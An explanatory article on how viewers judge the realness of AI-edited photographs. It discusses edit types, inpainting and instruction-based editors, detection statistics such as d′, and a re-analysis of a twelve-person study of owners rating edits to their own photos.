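# How Real AI-Edited Photographs Look to Viewers, and How the Type and Content of an Edit Change the Judgement

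## What a judgement of realness is and how it is measured

Generative photo editing means using an AI image model to change what an existing photograph shows. The tools are now common. Google Photos' Magic Eraser deletes unwanted objects, and Adobe's generative fill adds new content to a picture on request. The realness of an edited photograph is how real or believable a viewer says it looks. This judgement depends on both the picture and the exact question a researcher asks.

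A father might edit a holiday photograph of his family on a seafront by deleting a passer-by from the background, turning his daughter's blank expression into a smile and brightening the grey sky. Deleting the passer-by is a removal, in which the tool takes out an element and fills the gap. The changes to the smile and the sky are modifications, which alter something already in the picture. Putting a sailing boat on the water would be an addition, which introduces a new element. Widening the picture to show more of the promenade would be an extension, which continues the scene beyond the original frame or fills out its background.

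Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, used these four edit types to sort the changes that twelve people asked an AI tool to make to their own photographs. They also sorted the changes by edited content, meaning what the edit applies to: people, the environment, text such as captions and dates, or overall image properties such as brightness and contrast. The smile falls under people and the sky under environment, but lightening the whole photograph to improve a dull sky would count as editing an overall property. Removing the passer-by also falls under people, because that category includes bystanders, even though a viewer of the edited photograph sees a newly painted stretch of promenade where the person was.

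### Four meanings of "real"

Someone who asks whether the seafront picture is real may be asking any of four questions. The first is whether it looks like a photograph, which depends on light, texture, perspective and anatomy. If the tool worked well, it does. The second is whether anyone has altered it, and it contains three edits. The third is whether it shows what happened, which is harder to settle. The family did stand on that seafront, but under a grey sky, and the girl may have smiled a minute later or not at all that day. The fourth is whether the changes are acceptable, which depends on how the picture will be used. A grandmother who wants it for her wall may be delighted with it, while a newspaper's picture editor would refuse it.

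A photograph that nobody has altered can still mislead about what happened. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) points out that the photographer's position, the focal length, the depth of field and the lighting can give completely different impressions of the same object, even on film and with no later editing.

People keep some of these meanings apart in ordinary usage. MIT Media Lab's *How should AI-generated content be labeled* describes a working paper on how people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China understand possible labels. Participants linked "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" to content made with AI, but linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" on its own to misleading content, whether or not AI had produced it. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar pair of ideas. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*, a deep fake must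 falsely appear "authentic or truthful", where "authentic" fits a picture's origin and "truthful" fits what it depicts.

Regulators also distinguish routine changes from substantial ones. The European Commission exempts AI that only assists with "standard editing" from the duty to mark synthetic content. The draft guidelines, as the law firm Covington summarised them, exempted minor colour adjustments but not object removal or face alteration. On that reading, the brighter sky might not need a mark, but the missing passer-by and the new smile would. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, objects to the similar "Made with AI" labels on content platforms because a photographer who removes a stray object gets the same label as someone who fabricates an image. Viewers can tell from such a label that an image was altered, but it gives them little help in judging whether the alteration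 matters.

### How generative editing works

One common method is inpainting, in which a model generates new content inside a marked region of the photograph. Hugging Face's *Inpainting*, a guide for software developers, describes roughly the following procedure.

1. The user marks a region. The software stores it as a mask, a black-and-white image in which white means "fill this" and black means "keep this".
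2. The user describes what should be there. To erase rocks from a road, the guide's example uses the single word "road".
3. The software adds random noise to the picture. More noise lets the result depart further from the original.
4. The model takes the noise away in small steps, guided by the description and by the surroundings, until the region holds new content.

AI models that fill in a masked part of a photograph often change the area outside the mask too. Many of these models work on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder turns the entire photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) explain in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that the decoder redraws the whole photograph even when the model has not changed the numbers for the unmasked area. In one of their examples, the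 mask covers a nose, and the eye beside it comes out slightly distorted. Hugging Face also notes that dedicated inpainting models are more likely to change the unmasked area because developers train them to blend the new region smoothly into the old. Software can paste the original pixels back afterwards, but the join then looks less natural.

The other method needs no mask. The user writes an instruction, such as "remove the man in the background", and the model produces a complete new picture. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, trained an early editor of this type on artificial examples, which they made by combining a language model with an image generator. Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025), in *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describe a later one, a version of which Wu and colleagues gave to their participants. Its training goal is the conditional distribution

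p(x | y, c),

where y is the original photograph, c is the written instruction and x is the picture that comes out. The software encodes the original and places the resulting numbers beside those of a new picture, which begins as noise. The model then turns the noise into a picture while drawing on both the original and the instruction, and a decoder converts the result to pixels.

This procedure does not copy the untouched parts of the photograph. It generates the father's face, the railings and the sea again, and they resemble the original only as far as the model has learned to reproduce it. *SR-Edit* (2026) attributes the resulting drift to generation from noise, which acts on the whole image, so an edit can succeed while the background shifts, textures change or a person looks less like themselves. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor that beautified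 a person in one picture and moved an elephant in another, though the user had requested neither change. One of Wu and colleagues' participants asked for a crowd to be removed, and the edit also removed a pier.

*ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured drift, the change outside the region that an edit concerned, over 1,053 test edits with Qwen-Image-Edit, an instruction-based editor. It compared each original with its result using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when two images match more closely. A single edit gave 12.1 decibels, or a typical difference per pixel of about a quarter of the range from black to white. Feeding each result back in for further refinement lowered the figure to 9.9. Much of the drift came from working at a small image size. On a subset of 160 edits at the editor's preferred resolution, the figure was 22.3 decibels, or a typical difference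 of about 8 per cent. The measure also treats a slight shift in framing as a large change, so a viewer may notice far less change than it records.

The two methods overlap in practice. Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, observe that simplified tools such as chat interfaces often regenerate the picture by default, and they list altered identity, changed lighting, graininess and a cartoonish look among the common side effects. This matters for any study that sorts pictures by edit type, because a label such as "removal" describes what the user requested, while a viewer who finds the picture unconvincing may be reacting to an unintended change to a face.

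### Ratings and detection tasks

One of the two main ways researchers measure how real a picture looks is a realness rating, in which the viewer places the picture on a scale. Wu and colleagues asked how realistic or believable the edited photo appeared compared to the original, with 1 for "not at all realistic", 3 for "same as the original" and 5 for "even more realistic than the original". An edited copy can't be less altered than its original, so a viewer who gives a 5 must be judging something other than how much the photo was altered, perhaps the look of the picture or how well it matches the day it shows.

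Other studies use similar terms to measure different things. Batifol and colleagues had raters compare the output of competing image generators and choose "which image looks more real". The images were generated from written descriptions and recorded no event, so raters were judging only how much they looked like photographs. In *MIRROR* (2026), 50 participants classified images as real or AI-generated, and each image's "perceived realism" score was their confidence. A rating can record degrees of realness, and it lets viewers respond to whatever they notice. Two viewers can therefore both answer 4 and mean different things, and there is no correct answer to show which of them judged well.

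In a detection task, viewers say whether a picture is untouched or altered, and the researcher scores each answer as right or wrong. Deng showed 59 people a series of photographs, some untouched and some with one object replaced by AI, and asked whether AI had modified each one. Tasks that contrast real photographs with wholly generated images work the same way. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) showed 32 intelligence analysts one image at a time, with no time limit and the option to zoom in. The analysts chose "Real" or "AI-generated" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

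Viewers can also judge realness by comparing pairs of images. In the user study for *CannyEdit* (2025), an editing method, 137 participants saw an edited image beside a real one and picked the one more likely to be AI-edited. General users picked CannyEdit's images 49.2 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, compared with 76 to 89 per cent for images from other methods. Because viewers had to pick one image from each pair, a general tendency to suspect editing did not help them identify the edited one.

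A viewer can detect an edit and still judge the picture realistic. Someone might notice that the sky in a seafront photograph is too bright for the shadows, yet find the picture believable. They would succeed at a detection task and still give the picture a high realness rating. Failure to detect edits is easier to interpret, because if viewers cannot tell edited pictures from untouched ones, the edits have not made the pictures look less like photographs.

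### Hits, false alarms and d′

A viewer's hit rate is the share of altered pictures they call altered, and their false-alarm rate is the share of untouched pictures they call altered. Both rates are needed to measure how well a viewer can tell altered pictures from untouched ones, because someone who answers "altered" every time has a perfect hit rate without distinguishing between them.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines them:

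d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half corresponds to 0, about 84 per cent to 1, and about 16 per cent to −1. In the model behind the formula, every picture arouses some amount of suspicion. The amounts follow a bell curve for unaltered pictures, and a curve of the same shape, shifted towards more suspicion, for altered ones. The viewer says "altered" whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but does not change d′, which is the distance between the curves. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot tell altered pictures from unaltered ones.

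Take two invented viewers, each of whom judges 100 altered and 100 untouched pictures.

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 80 |
| False alarms | 30 | 50 |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
| Pictures called altered | 90 | 130 |
| z(hit rate) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.524 | 0.000 |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Viewers A and B are equally accurate and almost equally sensitive, yet B calls 40 more pictures altered. Their accuracy is equal only because half the pictures in the set are altered. If 180 of the 200 pictures were altered and both viewers kept the same rates, A would score 61 per cent and B 77 per cent, with no change in how well either can tell altered pictures from unaltered ones.

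Researchers report a viewer's readiness to say "altered" as a separate number, the criterion c. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) defines it as c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], so a negative value means the viewer leans towards calling pictures AI-made. Viewer A has a c of 0.14 and viewer B one of −0.42. The same paper adds half a point to each count before computing d′, because z has no finite value at 0 or 100 per cent and d′ could not otherwise be calculated for a viewer with a perfect score.

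Figures from real viewers are roughly similar in size to the invented ones. Nebioglu and colleagues showed 153 people pictures one at a time and asked whether each was real or AI-edited. The participants correctly identified 63.8 per cent of the ordinary inpainted pictures as edited and wrongly judged 28.4 per cent of the real ones to be edited, which gives a d′ of 0.92.

Viewers' readiness to suspect a picture can also change. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants called 63 per cent of images fake at first, but this tendency faded after a few images. Training can also change it. Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which lessons on spotting artificial faces raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real ones by 5. Their own half-hour course mainly improved accuracy on real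 images, by 14.2 points, so participants mistook fewer of them for fakes.

Some studies, such as Deng's, analyse accuracy on the altered pictures alone, which is a hit rate. A hit rate cannot measure how perceptive viewers are in general, because more suspicious viewers would also score higher. It is more useful for comparing kinds of edit within a single mixed session. Viewers who do not know what sort of picture comes next have to apply much the same threshold to all of them, so suspicion alone cannot easily explain a difference in hit rate between two kinds of edit.

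## How people rated AI edits of their own photographs

Twelve people in Wu and colleagues' study supplied photographs, requested edits and then rated how real the results looked. All were owners, meaning viewers who remember the photographed event, rather than strangers, who know only the picture.

### The editing session

The participants, all based in Australia, each attended one session of about 90 minutes at the University of Technology Sydney. They brought three photographs that mattered to them, taken roughly one, five and ten years earlier. Each photograph had to show at least one identifiable person, so even edits to skies and backgrounds changed pictures of people. After practising on a stock image, participants spent 30 to 40 minutes editing on a university laptop while thinking aloud. They then rated the edited pictures and were interviewed.

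Four open questions, asked in random order, guided the editing of each photograph. They covered the participant's state of mind at the time, the social context, the physical context and the content of the memory. For each question, the participant could write an instruction to the editor, reword it if the result was disappointing, or skip the question. With twelve participants, three photographs per person and four questions per photograph, there were 144 opportunities to edit. Participants skipped 39, most often on memory content (15) and state of mind (12), because they had no vivid memory to work from or felt that the photograph already matched their memory. The other 105 each produced one edited photograph.

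Some instructions asked for more than one change. Wu and colleagues counted "add sunshine and remove a stranger" as two edit requests, and in this way counted 133 requests across the 105 photographs. Participants, however, rated each photograph as a whole.

Wu and colleagues chose the "pro" version of FLUX.1 Kontext as the editor because it followed conversational instructions, made coherent pictures and did not keep participants' photographs. It was a strong editor of faces for its time. In tests by its developers, Batifol and colleagues, human judges ranked it first among the compared systems for keeping a character recognisable, and face-comparison software also ranked it first. The developers also published failures. Slightly rewording one instruction turned a successful edit into one where the woman no longer looked like herself, and when they asked the model to move a cup of coffee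 to the left, it added milk foam instead. Low ratings for faces in Wu and colleagues' study are therefore unlikely to come from an unusually poor tool, though they may reflect a weakness common to editors in 2025.

The guiding questions probably shaped what people asked for. The questions about state of mind and social context each led to 21 of the 62 modifications, and the question about memory content led to 13 of the 33 additions. People who ask for edits without such questions seem to want a different mix. *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* examined real requests of the kind freelance photo editors carry out. Deletion was the most common action, at 32.9 per cent, followed by adjustment at 16.9 per cent and addition at 12.3 per cent. In the Sydney sessions, 21.8 per cent of requests were removals and 46.6 per cent were modifications.

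The age of the photograph made less difference to what participants requested. They made 40 requests for the one-year-old pictures, 45 for the five-year-old ones and 48 for the ten-year-old ones. Requests about people stayed between 17 and 19 at every age, and those about the environment between 20 and 22. The photographs' ages are therefore unlikely to explain any difference in realness between people and environment edits.

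### Edits that failed

Wu and colleagues classed 16 of the 133 requests (12 per cent) as unsuccessful because the AI made an irrelevant or mismatched change, or no visible change. Eight of the 16 involved people.

The published averages cover 117 edits, the same as the number that succeeded. Subtracting the number of rated edits from the number of requests in each category gives the number of failures in that category.

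| | Requests | Rated | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | 62 | 52 | 10 | 16% |
| Addition | 33 | 29 | 4 | 12% |
| Removal | 29 | 28 | 1 | 3% |
| Extension | 9 | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| People | 54 | 46 | 8 | 15% |
| Environment | 62 | 57 | 5 | 8% |
| Overall properties | 11 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| Text | 6 | 5 | 1 | 17% |

The realness ratings therefore cover only edits in which the requested change appeared. The editor failed most often on modifications and, of the two large content groups, on people. These groups also scored lowest, so the averages leave out more attempts from the lowest-scoring groups. It is hard to tell how this affects the comparison, because a badly mismatched face might have been rated 1, while a picture with no visible change should be rated 3, for "same as the original".

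In response to failed edits, five participants began writing more detailed instructions or told the editor to leave the rest of the photograph alone, and four tried small changes before attempting anything that mattered to them. Later edits in a session may therefore have been more cautious or better specified.

### The ratings

The realness scale ran from 1 ("not at all realistic") through 3 ("same as the original") to 5 ("even more realistic than the original"). On a second five-point scale with the same midpoint, participants rated how strongly the edited photograph evoked an emotional connection to the memory. Standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings spread around the mean, are in brackets.

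| | Rated edits | Realness | Emotional connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | 8 | 4.38 (0.74) | 4.25 (0.71) |
| Removal | 28 | 4.29 (0.98) | 3.00 (0.67) |
| Addition | 29 | about 3.8 to 4.3 (calculated) | 4.17 (0.99) |
| Modification | 52 | 3.24 (1.48) | between removal and addition |
| Environment | 57 | 4.16 (1.14) | 3.75 (0.99) |
| People | 46 | 3.30 (1.41) | 3.13 (1.26) |

The other figures put the mean rating for additions between about 3.8 and 4.3, well above modifications. The 117 ratings have the same total whether they are added up by edit type or by edited content. Of the four content groups, environment edits had the highest mean and people edits the lowest, so the means for text and overall properties must lie between them. This limits the possible total, and therefore the mean for additions.

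Within the people group, edits to bodies averaged 3.43, edits to appearance, such as clothing, 3.29, and edits to faces 2.80. Faces are the only type or content with a reported mean below 3. Taken literally, the ratings mean that participants found both the average people edit and the average modification slightly more realistic than the untouched photograph. The study's main result is therefore a relative one, that changes to people gained less in realness than changes to surroundings did.

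Even the ratings for faces do not clearly show a loss of realness. Participants made 16 requests about faces, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.47, which is very wide for a five-point scale. With 15 or so ratings, the standard error of the mean is about 0.4, twice the mean's distance from the midpoint of 3. Some owners rated an altered face highly, and two said in the interviews that they liked a generated smile. The mean ratings for faces and the environment differed by 1.36 points, much more than the mean for faces differed from the midpoint.

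The wording of the scale makes the midpoint hard to interpret. The bottom label describes the edited picture alone, while the middle and top labels compare it with the original. Someone who finds an edited portrait fairly realistic, but a little less so than the original, has to choose between a 2, which is close to "not at all realistic", and a 3, which means no difference. Wu and colleagues' averages are therefore more reliable for comparing kinds of edit than for deciding whether a given kind made photographs look less real.

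Nine of the 54 requests about people did not concern faces, appearance or bodies. Six were about bystanders and three about a whole person, such as their size or position in the picture. Subtraction gives a rough mean rating for these nine. If all ratings were whole numbers, the rounded averages fit only one combination, with 15 rated edits to faces, 17 to appearance, 7 to bodies and 7 to bystanders or whole persons, and a mean of about 4.3 for the last group. Some ratings may not have been whole numbers, because 52 whole-number ratings cannot average 3.24, the figure given for modifications. Without that assumption, the mean for bystanders and whole persons is still at least 3.6, however the eight failures were distributed. These edits thus seem to have scored closer to environment edits than to edits of faces or clothes. Many of them probably deleted passers-by, which leaves a patch of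 background to judge rather than an altered person.

The realness and emotional connection scales measured more than how much participants liked an edit. Removals had the second-highest mean for realness but the lowest for emotional connection, at exactly 3.00. Deleting a stranger from the background left a believable photograph that moved its owner no more than before. At the other extreme, changes to the weather averaged 4.75 on both scales, though participants made only four such requests. Edits to people scored lower than edits to the environment on both scales, by 0.62 points for emotional connection and 0.86 for realness, so a general dislike of altered people may have lowered both ratings.

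### How edit type and edited content overlap

Participants requested different kinds of edits for people than for their surroundings. The following breakdown of the 133 requests uses Wu and colleagues' counts, with the number of removals calculated by subtraction.

| Edited content | Modification | Addition | Removal | Extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 54 |
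| Environment | 13 | 23 | 17 | 9 | 62 |
| Text and overall properties | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 62 | 33 | 29 | 9 | 133 |

Modifications made up 70 per cent of the people edits but only 21 per cent of the environment edits, and all nine extensions applied to the environment. The same 38 requests to modify people contribute heavily to the low averages for both modifications and people edits, so the study's two main differences may partly be the same difference.

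These counts show that neither edited content nor edit type alone would reproduce both differences. If realness depended only on content, with every people edit scoring 3.30 and every other edit 4.16, modifications would average 3.63 and removals 3.80. That gap is 0.17 points, compared with the 1.05 that Wu and colleagues found. If realness depended only on edit type, with every modification scoring 3.24, every removal 4.29 and so on, and additions at the middle of their calculated range, people edits would average 3.53 and environment edits 3.99, which is about half the reported gap.

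A different assumption comes closer, namely that only modifying a person lowered the rating and that all other edits, including adding people and deleting bystanders, scored 4.16. Modifications of people would then have to average 2.94 to produce the reported mean for people.

| Mean realness | Reported | Only content matters | Only type matters | Only modifying people matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
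| People | 3.30 | 3.30 (given) | 3.53 | 3.30 (given) |
| Environment | 4.16 | 4.16 (given) | 3.99 | 4.16 (given) |
| Modification | 3.24 | 3.63 | 3.24 (given) | 3.41 |
| Removal | 4.29 | 3.80 | 4.29 (given) | 4.16 |
| Extension | 4.38 | 4.16 | 4.38 (given) | 4.16 |

The last column, calculated from just two numbers, comes within about 0.2 points of all five reported means. It also fits the high ratings for edits to bystanders and whole persons. The calculation is rough because it uses all requests, not only the successful ones, and it can't rule out separate effects of type and content. But the reported averages are little evidence that modification makes a photograph look less real when no person is involved. The mean rating for the 13 modifications of the environment would test this directly, though such a small sample would provide only weak evidence.

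The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Wu and colleagues' definition of an extension includes the words "introduce new content", which could also describe an addition. They give a Superman costume as an example of an artistic element in the environment, although a costume is something a person wears. A few requests could reasonably be placed in a different cell of the table, and moving them might noticeably change the average in a cell with eight or nine edits.

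The requested edits varied in purpose as well as in type and content. Wu and colleagues identified eight intentions from what participants said about each request. The most common was to strengthen a mood or feeling (29 requests), followed by making the story clearer to others (25), adjusting someone's appearance (22) and removing or reducing distractions (17). Someone who adjusts a face usually wants it to look better or happier, while someone who deletes a passer-by wants a cleaner picture, so the two edits must achieve different things to satisfy the person who asked for them.

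### The size of the difference and its uncertainty

People and environment edits differed by 4.16 − 3.30 = 0.86 points. To compare this with the spread of the ratings, one can divide it by the pooled standard deviation, an average of the two groups' spreads weighted by their size:

√[(56 × 1.14² + 45 × 1.41²) / 101] ≈ 1.27.

The gap is therefore about 0.68 standard deviations, between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). If the ratings followed bell curves, a random environment edit would score higher than a random people edit a little more than two times in three. The gap between removals and modifications is slightly larger, at about 0.79 pooled standard deviations.

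Wu and colleagues described these differences but did not test whether they were statistically significant. An ordinary t-test would be misleading here because it assumes 103 independent ratings, and these came from only twelve people. On the published figures, it would give a p-value of about 0.001, meaning that a gap this large would appear by chance in about one in a thousand studies if no real difference existed.

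Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other. Some people give generous scores throughout, and some may object strongly to altered faces while others hardly mind. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, analysed the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers often take many measurements from each animal. Applied to the photographs, their model of edit i by person j is

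rating = β₀ⱼ + β₁ⱼXᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here X is 0 for an environment edit and 1 for a people edit. The term β₀ⱼ is the person's own average for environment edits, β₁ⱼ is the person's own gap between the two kinds, and e is whatever else affected that rating. The personal gap has two parts,

β₁ⱼ = γ + uⱼ,

where γ is the average gap in the wider population and uⱼ is how far this person departs from it. An ordinary t-test ignores both kinds of difference between people.

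If people differ only in how generous their ratings are, the ordinary test can miss a real effect. In simulations by Aarts and colleagues with ten clusters (here, ten people) and a small effect, it was about 25 per cent less likely to find the effect than a test that allowed for differences in generosity. If the gap itself varies between people, the ordinary test too often finds an average effect where there is none. Aarts and colleagues generated 10,000 sets of data with no average effect for each combination of conditions. The ordinary test should have given a significant result in 5 per cent of them, but it did so in about 20 per cent when the effect varied only slightly between clusters, and in up to about 50 per cent when it varied more.

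The reason is visible in the uncertainty of the average gap. If all twelve people contributed equally, its variance would be roughly

τ²/12 + σ²(1/57 + 1/46),

where τ is the standard deviation of the personal gaps and σ that of the remaining variation between ratings. Collecting more edits from the same people shrinks the second term but leaves the first as it was. Only more people can reduce it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that τ was one point. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap, which an ordinary test puts at about 0.35 to 1.37, would then stretch from roughly zero to 1.7.

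A better analysis would calculate each participant's average rating for people edits and for environment edits, then test the twelve differences. A multilevel model, which estimates γ and τ together from all the ratings, would use more of the information. Aarts and colleagues recommend at least ten clusters (here, participants) with five observations of each kind per cluster, and thirty clusters to estimate reliably how much the effect varies. Wu and colleagues' twelve participants rated an average of 3.8 people edits and 4.8 environment edits each, so this comparison falls just short of the first standard and far short of the second. For faces, with little more than one rating per participant, the data would provide almost no information for such a model.

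When one instruction changed both a face and the sky, the photograph's single score counted once as a people edit and once as an environment edit. This makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is, since 117 successful edits rest on at most 105 ratings. The double counting also brings the two averages closer together, so the difference between photographs with only a people edit and those with only an environment edit may be larger than 0.86. Wu and colleagues could check this by repeating the comparison using only photographs with one requested edit. There are at least 77 of these, because 105 photographs share 133 requests.

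Participants chose their own edits, and no statistical model can fully correct for that. Owners asked for a new expression when they were unhappy with the one in the photograph, so the edited faces were ones that somebody already wanted to change. The edits also differed in difficulty. Deleting a distant passer-by requires a plausible patch of pavement, but a new smile has to suit a face that the photograph's owner knows well. Every rater also knew exactly what had changed and could compare the edit with the original. To find out whether altering people in itself makes a photograph less believable, researchers would have to assign the edits at random, for instance by having the same set of photographs edited once in the face and once in the background.

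## The view that viewers respond to visible errors

Owners may have given altered people low ratings simply because the editor rendered them badly. A new smile is harder to render than a patch of pavement because the lips, teeth, cheeks and eyes have to change together. Most people also know faces well enough to notice when one of these is slightly wrong. If this explanation is correct, viewers respond to visible errors and have no particular objection to altered people. Those errors would be more common or more noticeable in faces and hands than in skies and pavements.

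The explanation fits the low ratings that Wu and colleagues reported for faces and the high ratings for removals and extensions, which mostly require plausible background. If it is right, the gap in ratings between edits to people and edits to surroundings should shrink as editors improve, and disappear with an editor that makes no visible errors.

### Damage outside the edited region

An experiment by Nebioglu and colleagues shows how much small rendering errors can matter, even outside the region being edited. The 153 participants, from ten countries, each judged 20 pictures with no time limit and no feedback. Some pictures were untouched photographs. Others were ordinary inpaintings, in which the software had redrawn the whole photograph while filling the marked region. For the rest, the researchers kept the generated content in that region but restored the original pixels everywhere else.

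Participants correctly judged 71.6 per cent of the untouched photographs, 63.8 per cent of the ordinary inpaintings and 56.2 per cent of the edits with restored surroundings. Restoring the surroundings left the generated content unchanged, so the 7.6-point drop between the two kinds of edit must come from the rest of the picture. Viewers had detected the ordinary inpaintings partly by noticing slight damage to things the software had not been asked to change. Their sensitivity, d′, fell from 0.92 to 0.73, so about a fifth of it had depended on this damage.

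Most of the viewers' sensitivity therefore came from the edited region itself. They were about twice as likely to say "edited" about these pictures as about untouched ones, so Nebioglu and colleagues understate what viewers could see when they describe 56.2 per cent as close to guessing.

The effect of the damage depended heavily on what the picture showed. The next table covers only pictures where the edited region was away from the most eye-catching content.

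| Pictures | Eye-catching content outside the edit | Ordinary inpainting recognised | Restored version recognised | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity portraits | Faces | 70.6% | 55.1% | 15.5 |
| Street scenes | Signs and lettering | 61.7% | 56.5% | 5.2 |
| Indoor scenes | None | 57.9% | 57.3% | 0.6 |

Once the original faces were put back, viewers recognised edits to portraits no more often than edits to rooms. The damage that had revealed the edits to portraits was small. Face-recognition software gave the damaged faces an average similarity to the originals of 0.912, where identical images score 1. This is good evidence that slight errors in a face can make a whole photograph look edited. The size of the effect may differ with current tools, because the pictures came from older open models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022.

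The result also poses a problem for the view it supports. Because Wu and colleagues' editor regenerated the whole picture each time, a request for a brighter sky could also have damaged a face and lowered the rating for that environment edit. Such damage would bring the ratings for people and environment closer together. The view can therefore explain the lower ratings for people only if errors are larger when a face or body is the target of the edit.

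### Sensing an edit without locating it

If viewers react to particular errors, we might expect them to point these out. In *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark*, Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to judge 1,000 pictures, half of them untouched and half inpainted, in batches of 20, and to draw boxes around any region they suspected. Their accuracy was 0.69 in the paper's text and 0.67 in its results table.

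Their boxes were much less accurate. The researchers scored each box by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the viewer's box and the true one, divided by the total area they cover. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.15, which is what two boxes of equal size would score if they shared about a quarter of their area.

The overall figure of 0.15 probably includes untouched photographs, which would lower the average because they have no true region to find. The researchers had used an AI model, GPT-4o, to sort the edits by how convincing they were. The overlap was 0.13 for the half it classed as deceiving and 0.28 or 0.40 for the less convincing edits, which implies an average of at least 0.2 across the edited pictures. Even an overlap of 0.2 to 0.27 would mean that viewers often knew a picture was edited without knowing where.

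Viewers can correctly judge that a picture was edited without locating the edit if they respond to a quality of the whole picture, such as an odd smoothness or inconsistent lighting. They can also notice a real error away from the replaced object. The software had completely redrawn some pictures in the collection, so a viewer could have boxed a distorted face beside the replaced object. The answer "edited" would be right but the box would score zero, even though the viewer had seen damage of the kind in Nebioglu and colleagues' experiment.

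Participants noticed unconvincing edits much more often than convincing ones. They recognised 74 per cent of the edits that GPT-4o had classified as unrealistic at first sight, but only 35 per cent of the deceiving ones, which it had misidentified as the original or could not distinguish from it. The visible-error view would predict this difference, but the result does not separate the effect of poor rendering from that of implausible content, because a picture can also seem unrealistic when a well-drawn object does not belong in the scene.

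### Kinds of visible error

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* provides the fullest catalogue of such errors. The study had 50,444 participants and mixed 149 real photographs with 450 pictures wholly generated, not edited, by Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers recorded the errors in each of the 218 AI pictures that fewer than 80 per cent of viewers had recognised as AI-generated. Viewers could comment on why they thought a picture was AI-generated, and a language model sorted the 34,675 comments by topic.

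| Kind of error | Examples | Share of the 218 pictures | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, an overlong neck, merged bodies | 51.4% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, a glossy or cinematic look | 39.0% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a bag strap that melts into a jacket, garbled text | 58.7% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows that diverge, a reflection that does not match | 9.2% | 15% |
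| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral | 5.5% | 4% |

Viewers mentioned anatomy about three times as often as functional errors, although functional errors appeared in slightly more of the examined pictures. This suggests that people look at bodies first, as the visible-error view requires. The comparison is rough, because the comments also covered easier pictures, where a mangled hand may have been the obvious error to mention. All the AI pictures also showed people, so viewers always had some anatomy to criticise.

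Detection rates give the view less support. Viewers recognised 65.0 per cent of pictures with an anatomical error, 64.9 per cent with a stylistic one and 64.1 per cent with a functional one. Many pictures contained several kinds of error, so the comparison is imprecise, but viewers do not seem to have recognised pictures with errors in bodies much more often than pictures with errors in objects. They did notice errors in bodies sooner, as viewers with unlimited time did 18 points better on functional errors than viewers who had one second, compared with 11 points for anatomical and stylistic errors.

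Close-up faces were among the easier subjects to fake. Viewers recognised 72.7 per cent of AI portraits as fake, compared with 77.2 per cent of AI pictures showing one person's whole body. Portraits usually have a simple pose and a blurred background, which leaves fewer places for errors. The result counts against the idea that AI models generally render faces badly. But an edited portrait also has to keep looking like a particular person, a requirement that doesn't apply to portraits of invented people.

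The main objection to this view is that viewers in the same experiment accepted some AI pictures with visible errors and rejected some real photographs, which contained no AI errors. One AI picture had errors in a woman's hand, the texture of her face, the table and the wall panels, yet only 38 per cent of viewers recognised it as generated. Only 28 per cent believed that the least trusted real photograph was real. Owners can also forgive errors, and one of Wu and colleagues' participants gave 4 out of 5 to a picture with misspelled balloons.

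A defender of the view could reply that only errors people can see should count, and that the flaws in the accepted picture were too faint. That is reasonable, but the defender then needs a measure of visibility other than whether viewers rejected the picture. Otherwise the claim that people reject pictures with visible errors becomes true by definition. The reply also doesn't explain the rejected photograph. The defender would have to add that people who are looking for fakes sometimes mistake an odd shadow or an awkward pose for an error. That may well be true of a detection task, but then the judgement depends on what viewers take to be an error, and good rendering can't guarantee that they will find none.

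### When the face becomes somebody else's

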